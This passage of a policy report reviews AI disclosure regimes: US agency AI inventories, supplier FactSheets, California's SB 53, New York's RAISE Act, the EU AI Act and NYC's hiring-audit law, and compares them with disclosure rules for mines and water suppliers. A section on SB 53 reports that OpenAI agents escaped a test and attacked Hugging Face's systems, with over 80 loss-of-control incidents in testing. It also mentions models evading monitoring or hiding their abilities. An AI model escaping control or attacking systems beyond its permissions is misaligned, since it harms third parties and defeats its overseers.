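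The category an agency chooses also determines what it must disclose. In 2025, agencies had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals only for "high-impact" uses already in operation. Of the 272 matched uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were not classed as high-impact a year later. Agencies moved 16 of these to "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a written reason. They moved the other 28 to "not high-impact", which requires none, and gave no reason for 18 of those 28.

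Even the written reasons were often uninformative. The Justice Department used the same sentence in all 32 of its "presumed" entries to deny that the system's output was a principal basis for any significant decision. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) often argues that a human reviews the output. Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls this defence a fallacy in the opinion piece *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. An officer may defer to a score, or never examine the cases that a system ranks last. The agency may avoid the questions by pointing to human review, although the 2025 form requires very little information about how that review works.

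Agencies also left blank some questions they had previously answered. Das and colleagues looked at four questions that agencies had to answer about the same AI uses in both 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department supplied 89% of the answers added in 2025, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 84% of those removed, so a national trend in these figures would mostly reflect how two departments filled in the form.

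The VA's entry for one of its systems, the Care Assessment Needs Score, was unusually full in 2024. It listed laboratory results, medical conditions and social history among the data, and named race, sex, age and socioeconomic status as factors in the model. In 2025 the VA left all these fields blank, with no sign that the system had changed. The VA filled in some of its other blanks late. After a deadline in April 2026, it completed its risk-management answers for most uses and moved the rest to categories that no longer required them.

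### What a citizen could learn from one entry

If a US immigration agent photographs a woman in the street and tells her that a phone app has identified her, she could look up the app, Mobile Fortify, in the inventory that DHS published in January 2026. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), she would find there that the app compares faces and fingerprints with government records and that agents had used it since May 2025.

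She could also learn who supplied and ran the technology. The entry was the first official confirmation that the Japanese company NEC supplied it, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. A copy of the entry in the online catalogue *US Department of Homeland Security* adds that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs the matching models, while Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sees only the results. Responsibility is spread across several organizations, an example of the problem of many hands, but she could at least identify them.

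In the entry, ICE admitted that it had classed the app as high-impact and was already using it, but had not finished an impact assessment, identified the potential impacts or set up an appeal process. This admission is the most valuable part of the entry, and a lawyer or legislator could quote it as the agency's own account.

But the woman could not find out how often the app misidentifies people or how many people agents have scanned, because the 2025 form has no field for either. She could learn from the inventory that there is no appeal process, but she still had no way to appeal. The entry also came late, eight months after agents started using the app and after the news site 404 Media had revealed the app.

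She would also have to take the entry largely on trust. In 2024 Congress's audit office, GAO, recommended that DHS start checking the accuracy of what it submits. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), GAO had found by February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information, though the entries gave little detail about how well immigration enforcement tools perform. But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards. The two judgements may partly reflect different tests, since an answer of "in progress" could pass a check for completeness and still be useless to a reader.

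### What suppliers told their buyers

American governments buy most of their AI from private companies, so officials often depend on suppliers for information about it. In 2023 a group of state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 public bodies as members. The coalition wrote a form for suppliers, the AI FactSheet, with 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance and governance. It keeps a public registry of completed forms.

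Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed FactSheets from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure). They also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Suppliers were best at explaining what a product was for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one FactSheets had no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. Developers who write model cards on Hugging Face leave similar gaps.

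An accuracy figure can also mislead. One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefit, and the supplier tested it on 80 easy questions about opening hours and 20 about benefits. The chatbot could score 90% by getting all the easy questions right but only half of the benefits questions.

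Many suppliers treated the form as an advertisement. One promised to "revolutionize government operations". Another, asked about performance, claimed that its product cut report-writing time by 70% to 90%. That figure is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show whether the reports were correct. The coalition's searchable registry encourages such answers because it also serves as a marketplace, where a FactSheet may be the first thing a customer sees about a product.

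Suppliers were also reluctant to answer because they feared that competitors would read their answers, either in the registry or through a public records request. One called its methods "our edge". Some suppliers could not answer because they lacked the information. For example, a small company that builds a product on OpenAI's GPT-4 doesn't know what data OpenAI used to train the model.

The buyers wanted different information. One official cared only about whether the AI solved the problem, not how it worked. Others wanted to know where the training data came from, or whether a supplier would keep training its model on the city's data. Many public bodies lack the expertise to interpret technical answers. The coalition mainly checks FactSheets for completeness rather than accuracy, so each government has to judge the answers itself.

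In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies that sold mainly to other businesses scored best, which suggests that buyers can make companies disclose more. The FactSheet results show that asking suppliers for information isn't enough to make them disclose it. A customer with a large contract can demand an answer in private, but competitors and strangers may also read what a supplier writes on a public form.

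Kuehnert and colleagues did not follow purchases from start to finish, and they describe none that a FactSheet changed. But they found that FactSheets helped start conversations. A privacy specialist in a city's IT department said that one supplier had felt safe enough to give honest but imperfect answers because it knew the city wasn't trying to catch it out. Officials can also use a vague answer to work out what to ask next. If a supplier claims to control bias through "a mandatory human review process", an official can ask who does the reviewing, how long they have for each case and whether they can overrule the system.

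Kuehnert and colleagues recommend adding independent audits, trial runs and tests to these conversations. A contract could go further by making the supplier's answers binding, requiring a test on the city's own cases and letting the city cancel if the product fails. The researchers don't test whether such terms work, but the terms would add consequences that a voluntary form lacks.

The researchers interviewed only suppliers with 200 or fewer staff, so a company as large as Microsoft might behave differently. They worked in partnership with the coalition's leaders but still criticised its form. Their scores measure how much information a supplier disclosed, not whether the information was true.

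### Can better forms fix this?

Some of these faults are easy to fix by changing the questions. When the US government replaced an open question about the type of AI with a fixed list, the share of entries with an answer rose from 44% in 2023 to 99% in 2025. After it reworded a question about who had developed each system, blank answers fell from about one in five to under 3%. But a fixed list can make answers less specific, because an agency that once named a particular statistical method might now just choose "classical machine learning".

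Das and colleagues also propose that each system keep the same identification number from year to year and that old answers stay visible. Agencies would have to explain every change of category, and the form would distinguish late answers from those the law allows them to withhold. These changes would take little work compared with collecting thousands of entries, and they would let readers see whether an agency had changed its system or only its description.

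A better form can't give a supplier information that OpenAI keeps secret. That problem requires either pressure on OpenAI or tests of its model that work without its help. A better form also can't make it safe to publish a method that competitors want to copy, but the supplier could describe the method to the buyer confidentially.

The four studies are good evidence that publishing a form is not enough, but they leave open what a full and verified register would achieve, because they mostly examined documents that left out the information people would need to act. To show that disclosure cannot work, a researcher would have to find that nothing changed even after accurate and complete entries reached people with the power to act, and none of the four studies did this.

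### Has anyone used an entry to win a change?

Journalists read the inventories. FedScoop and Biometric Update reported news from the January list, and reporters have compared later versions with it. But none of the four studies set out to trace an entry to a change brought about by a journalist, a court or an affected person.

In 2019, U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced Hurricane Score, a tool that scored noncitizens living in the community from one to five, with higher scores for those who seemed more likely to abscond. The score could affect how strictly ICE supervised someone. In the 2024 AI inventory, ICE acknowledged a risk of bias and reported a process for contesting an outcome. In 2025, ICE did not explain why it no longer mentioned bias or why it now reported that the law ruled out an appeal.

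DHS retired the tool in July 2026, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). DHS gave no reason, so we can't credit the inventory with this change in conduct. A researcher quoted by FedScoop guessed that the tool hadn't worked as ICE had hoped. ICE also retired a tool for screening job applicants' résumés, after NBC News had reported that an error in such a tool had sent recruits to offices without training. It is unclear whether that was the same tool, but the error became public through reporters rather than the inventory.

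Other revisions in July may have changed only the record. ICE moved a licence plate reader from "deployed" back to "pilot" and deleted its answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in progress". Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards, so the new label may have freed ICE from having to apply them without any change in how agents used the reader. CBP removed the high-impact label from an identity tool for travellers, deleted its description of the safeguards and gave no explanation.

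The update also showed that the earlier list was wrong. In January, ICE had reported that a translation tool was not yet in use, but in July it gave a start date of June 2025. Officers had therefore used a high-impact tool in immigration interviews for about a year before ICE disclosed this in the inventory.

The threat of consequences might have produced some of the progress. The White House budget office had told agencies to stop using any high-impact system that lacked the required safeguards by 3 April 2026. DHS had filled in most of the missing answers by July, three months late. Outsiders can't tell from these entries whether DHS had introduced the safeguards or only described them, and they don't know what protected people in the meantime.

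In October, DHS adopted a policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*). If a journalist finds a missing safeguard in a future inventory, the department may therefore have officially allowed the omission.

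## Disclosure laws for AI and how far companies have complied

AI companies now face some disclosure duties set by legislatures, which they can't waive the way the Department of Homeland Security can waive the AI directive it wrote for itself. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most capable models, and the European Union's AI Act covers a wider group. There is more evidence about New York City's Local Law 144, which covers employers that use hiring software. The city has enforced it since July 2023.

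### What the three laws for developers require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a foundation model with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it looks for and responds to catastrophic risks, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it widely inside the company. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It can include this in a system card. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

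SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. Risk summaries under SB 53 therefore don't have to mention biased hiring decisions or bad medical advice.

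New York's legislature originally passed a tougher bill in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She agreed with legislators to bring it into line with California's law, SB 53, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Much of the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats SB 53 word for word. But it requires developers to describe their precautions "in detail", and it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services where large developers must register.

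The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, and further duties on those whose models have "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can follow a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

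| | SB 53, as signed in 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Information for the public | Safety framework, and risk summaries with each new model | The same | Summary of training data |
| Information for officials only | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days | The same, but incident reports within 72 hours | Technical documents on request, and reports of serious incidents |
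| Enforcer | State Attorney General | State Attorney General and the new office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Figures on safety spending | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, including impact assessments, but kept the dates for general-purpose models.

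The penalties differ enormously. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and a fine of 3% on that revenue would come to almost $1 billion. California's largest fine for a single false statement is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every 12 minutes over that period, though the state could bring several violations together.

Of the three, Europe's rules come closest to covering safety spending. Developers must record the computing power and energy used in training, but they give these figures to the AI Office rather than the public, and the figures don't separate out safety work. The Code also asks signatories to give the people who manage risk enough staff, money and compute, but doesn't make them publish the amounts. In New York, the new office may consider additional requirements to publish information that would improve safety and transparency. It could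 perhaps use this power to ask for a breakdown of compute without a new law.

The American laws also give the public no information about the risks of models that companies use only internally, which system cards already cover badly. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies publish their assessments of these risks. The final amendments made the assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Companies now send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York, the responsible state office has to agree to the schedule. SB 53 doesn't expressly let California's officials demand the full assessment behind a summary.

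Neither American law requires an outside audit. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but one that used none could presumably comply by saying so.

### Promises that a state can enforce

Both American laws require a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, which makes promises that used to be voluntary legally binding. If OpenAI had made its 20% compute promise in a framework under SB 53, California could have sued the company for breaking it.

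However, the company decides what to promise, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A vague promise is much less likely to lead to a fine than a precise one, so the company's lawyers have good reason to prefer vagueness. The four leading companies that weakened their pledges to pause could do so again under SB 53 if they explained why.

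An early dispute under the law was about what a company's own framework required. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework called for extra protection against models that deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The company had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, which said that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. To win a case like this, the Attorney General would first have to prove what the company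 had promised.

In September the group made another complaint, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint should be easier to check than the earlier one because anyone can look for a missing document, although a court might still have to decide whether OpenAI was required to publish it. Both complaints are allegations by one group about one company, so they don't show how well the industry complies.

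SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception would probably protect Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, because the statement matched the company's central estimate. A law against lying does little to stop companies from making true statements that omit important facts.

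### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. This was the first serious trial of SB 53, California's AI safety law, but the law did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

The gap comes from the definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report. The definition has four categories. Loss of control over a model and theft of its weights count only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the definition of that risk involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test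 designed to provoke such behaviour. An attack that damages another company's computers but hurts nobody can easily fall outside all four categories. Legislators had narrowed some of them to incidents that cause harm, according to the California State Assembly's list of amendments.

Even if the attack had qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to the Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. California exempts these reports from its public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

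*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 before it became law, asked California in August to strengthen it. The company changed its mind after an embarrassing accident, and there is no sign that anything it published under SB 53 prompted the change.

The state has responded mainly by using older powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, while his office continued to monitor whether AI companies were obeying California law (the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). On 16 November he sued the company under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds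 of AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled people by assuring them that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. A published assurance can be useful even if few people read it at the time, because a court can later compare it with what the company did. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it takes such misbehaviour seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The court has not yet tested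 the allegations.

The figure of 80 incidents became public because an official could demand answers, and even he says he got too few. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, even a state with subpoena powers has struggled to get the full list of incidents, and a member of the public reading system cards would have had little chance of finding it.

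SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, to give officials another source of information. A company may not punish staff who work on the risk of critical incidents for reporting concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. This protection doesn't cover speaking to outside evaluators, as Tomek Korbak did with METR before OpenAI dismissed him, though other laws might.

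### Fuller documents or more guarded ones?

It is hard to tell whether SB 53 has improved companies' documents. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, before the law's requirements took effect, and the legislature acknowledged in the law that the major developers already did this voluntarily. A framework that appeared in 2026 might therefore have been published without SB 53.

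A useful comparison would count the specific commitments, such as a promise to run a named test before every release, in the same company's frameworks from before and after SB 53. Counting documents or pages wouldn't settle the question, because the law could easily increase the number of documents while reducing the number of firm commitments in them. OpenAI's dispute over its ambiguous safeguards shows how a company can benefit from loose wording, but OpenAI wrote that wording before the law took effect, so it can't be a reaction to the law's penalties.

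The European Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. It could do much more than California to a company that fails to manage its risks. But we could conclude little from a lack of fines in the first few months, because investigations take time and older models have another year to comply.

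Outsiders will also find it difficult to judge how the documents companies submit in Europe change over time. Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories send their frameworks and reports on each model to the AI Office, but publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company could therefore tell the AI Office more while telling the public less. Signing the Code isn't a reliable sign of public openness, since Mistral signed all of it and scored 18 in the 2025 transparency index, while Meta refused to sign and scored 31.

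### Hiring tools in New York City

Local Law 144 requires a much simpler disclosure. An employer in New York City that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before using it. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool on them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine employers up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

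The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group the tool selects most often, which gives the "impact ratio". For example:

| Group | Applicants | Selected by the tool | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 60 | 20% | 0.67 |

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law doesn't require tests for age or disability.

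American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer in this example could publish its ratio of 0.67 and keep using its hiring tool. But a rejected woman's lawyer could use the figure in a discrimination case under other laws. Employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason not to publish them.

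An audit can also look reassuring because it combines data from several employers. Suppose a supplier's tool selects 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,700 of 10,000 women across all the employers that use it, a ratio of 0.90. At one of those employers, it might select 60 of 200 men but only 30 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.50. The city's rules let that employer rely on the combined audit as long as it contributed its own data, so an applicant reading the summary on its website would see 0.90.

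For the 2024 study "Null Compliance", Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, less than 5% in each case.

These numbers don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters also read the CVs can decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. If only 20 of the 391 employers had tools covered by the law, 18 audits would mean 90% compliance. If 200 did, it would mean 9%. The researchers couldn't see which employers used which tools, so they couldn't calculate the rate, a problem they called "null compliance".

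The same uncertainty undermines the economic argument that people can identify bad companies by their failure to disclose. Job applicants can't conclude that a silent employer has a biased tool, because it may not use one. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups similarly, or employers with low ratios may have decided that the law didn't apply to them and not published their audits.

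"Auditing Work", also from 2024, gives some support to the second explanation. For the paper, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the law, including auditors. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so far that most companies thought their tools were exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and suppliers. Sixteen interviews can't establish how many companies claimed an exemption, but they suggest that some employers that disclosed nothing did use the software.

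The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these may not be violations, because the auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covered, but the difference suggests that the department's checks were not very thorough.

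The department mainly waited for complaints and received two in the law's first two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Even a working helpline would have had a limited effect, because an employer that ignores the law also doesn't send the notice that would have told applicants about the tool.

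None of these studies tested whether hiring tools became fairer, so some suppliers may have improved a tool after a bad audit without the studies detecting it. The studies do show that a law can specify the contents of a disclosure, down to the formula, and still leave the public unable to tell who should have made one.

### The arguments over mandatory disclosure

If a company voluntarily reports that its model failed a safety test, a competitor that reports nothing may look safer. Requiring both to report removes this disadvantage. SB 53's preamble says that voluntary reports were not consistent enough and calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. It notes that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI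 law.

The American laws provide the common minimum but little standardisation. Each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds for danger, so two frameworks may measure different things. Local Law 144, by contrast, fixes the measure but leaves employers to decide whether they have to publish it. A better law would combine SB 53's clear test of who is covered with a required set of figures. It could also require an employer that claims an exemption to say so publicly and give its reason, so that others could check the claim.

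Compliance costs are a fair objection for small companies, but summarizing risk assessments shouldn't be a heavy burden for a company that has more than $500 million in revenue and already writes system cards. However, under the revenue test, a new company with billions from investors and hardly any sales could train an extremely capable model and publish little more than its release date and intended uses.

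A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers redact such material, as well as trade secrets. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions. This seems a sensible compromise, though it depends on an investigator eventually asking for the original.

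Some companies may argue that the constitution protects their secrets. Another California law, AB 2013, has required developers since January 2026 to publish a summary of the data they use to train generative AI. xAI sued to block it in late 2025, arguing partly that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, and also that it takes trade secrets without payment (Simpson, 2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that AB 2013 doesn't say how detailed the "high-level summary" must be. A company could comply with a vague paragraph, which weakens both the law and the claim that the law gives away secrets. If courts accepted xAI's broader argument, it could also threaten any rule requiring companies to publish how they divide their compute.

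The remaining worry is that disclosure will become a box-ticking exercise. The first item SB 53 requires in a transparency report is the address of the developer's website, where the developer must publish the report. Such items are harmless, but a compliance department can complete them without learning anything about the model. Summarising risk assessments is more demanding because someone has to do the assessments first. Officials would still need to read the summaries and question the weak ones, or companies will learn that minimal summaries are enough.

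### What Congress could change

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

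Congress has considered overriding state AI laws. In May 2025 its leaders discussed a ten-year ban on enforcing them, which the Senate later rejected 99 to 1. California Attorney General Bonta and other state attorneys general then opposed an attempt to override state laws through the annual defence bill, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was before Congress in mid-November 2026 but had not passed.

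Any federal law's effect on disclosure would depend on whether it added to the state laws or replaced them. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it. Officials in California and New York can also let a developer follow any future federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's own, provided the federal standards are at least as strict, though New York would still require copies of the reports.

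A federal agency with its own inspectors could check companies' claims far better than California's emergency office, which mostly receives summaries. But if Congress overrode the state laws and had companies send their safety documents to that agency confidentially, the public would lose its legal right to see the frameworks and risk summaries that large developers must now publish.

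## What disclosure rules did in other industries

California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and covers only a handful of large developers, so researchers can't yet measure its effect on how those developers behave. Governments have required disclosures from mines, water suppliers, factories, restaurants and hospitals for much longer, and economists have compared organisations that had to publish with similar ones that didn't, sometimes across tens of thousands of sites.

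### Comparing two changes

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Reported salmonella infections in the county fell by about a fifth that year, which looks like a success. But they fell further in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants, according to figures in Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*:

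| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1997 | 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (grades from 1998) | 20.0 | 16.1 | −3.9 |
| Orange County (no grades) | 20.3 | 12.0 | −8.3 |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that the rule covers. Here that gives −3.9 − (−8.3) = +4.4, or 4.4 extra infections per 100,000 people. It is very unlikely that the grades caused them. One county's rate can rise or fall for many reasons, so a serious study uses many places and years.

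The method is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before the rule. They can also run placebo tests, in which they pretend the rule began in a different year or place. If an "effect" still appears, something other than the rule is probably causing it.

### Mine safety records in company accounts

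In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mines to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks and financial markets. SEC-registered companies that own American mines must now list serious safety citations, proposed fines and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. Most must also file a notice within four business days if an inspector finds an imminent danger.

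The federal mine safety agency had published this information on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. The new rule therefore changed where people could read the records and made each company add up the figures for all its mines. This rule is the closest parallel to requiring an AI company to put safety figures in its accounts.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to report with 23,533 whose owners did not. Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the mines whose owners did not have to report. The injury figure includes only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week, which are hard to hide.

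The fall in citations is less conclusive, because an inspector might downgrade a serious citation to keep it out of a company's accounts. But minor citations, which companies don't have to disclose, also fell. If downgrading explained the fall in serious citations, minor ones should have become more common or stayed the same.

A bigger worry is that the rule followed a disaster, and public anger may have put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones. To check this, Christensen and colleagues looked at 2006, when another mining disaster led to a safety law that applied to every mine. Mines owned by listed and private companies responded alike to both, which makes public anger a less likely explanation for the later difference. However, the two disasters may not have affected companies in the same way.

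Improving safety also reduced the coal mined per hour of work by 7.1% relative to the comparison group, which cost the companies about 0.9% of their revenue.

Investors seem to have paid more attention to the filings than to the website. Before the rule, share prices did not noticeably change when the agency posted an imminent danger order. After the rule, they fell by an average of 0.7% over five days, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker than for the injuries. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a company filed a notice as when the order appeared only on the website. Managers may also have acted because they had to sign the reports, so investor pressure may not explain the whole improvement.

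### Drinking water reports

Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to give their customers a yearly report that discloses any violations of drinking water standards. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers must mail the report, while smaller ones can use cheaper methods, such as printing it in a newspaper.

Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts for *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008). They compared suppliers that had to mail customers a water quality report with smaller ones that didn't. According to their own summary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, mailing the report reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

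*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) extended the work to 46,900 suppliers across the country. It matched each supplier with more than 500 customers, which had to at least publish its report, with a similar smaller one that only had to provide a report on request. Health violations at the larger suppliers fell by about 33% and stayed lower until the data ended in 2001. For a typical supplier, that meant one violation every twelve or thirteen years instead of about every eight.

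The two studies found effects of similar size, but they differ on whether the effect came from posting the report. In Massachusetts it appeared among suppliers that had to post, while the main national analysis found no clear extra benefit from posting. The national result also disappeared in one check that left out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers. Gaps in the records further weaken the evidence. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the national database.

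Lost sales probably don't explain the improvement, because customers can't easily change their water supplier and drink only a tiny part of the water they buy. In their summary of the Massachusetts study, Bennear and Olmstead favoured political pressure as the explanation. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything, because suppliers already had to report violations to the state. In the later study, Baker and colleagues found that the effect did not depend on a county's income, education or politics, and thought it more likely that suppliers had improved their procedures. That finding isn't strong evidence against political pressure, because people of every income and party object to bacteria in their water.

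Suppliers could have reduced one danger by increasing another. Chlorine kills microbes, and a supplier worried about publicity might have added more of it, but it can leave by-products that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues tested for this version of the multitask problem and found no rise in by-product violations. But such violations were very rare, and regulators had not yet set limits for some by-products.

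### Greenhouse gases and toxic releases

Since 2013, British companies listed on a stock exchange have had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Benedikt Downar and colleagues found in "The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance" (2021) that these companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to other European companies, with no significant loss of profit margin. As with the mines, many of the figures were already public, because large plants reported them under Europe's carbon trading scheme. That scheme also made companies pay for emissions and had outside verifiers check the amounts. Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013, so it is hard to tell how much of any cut at power stations came from the reporting rule.

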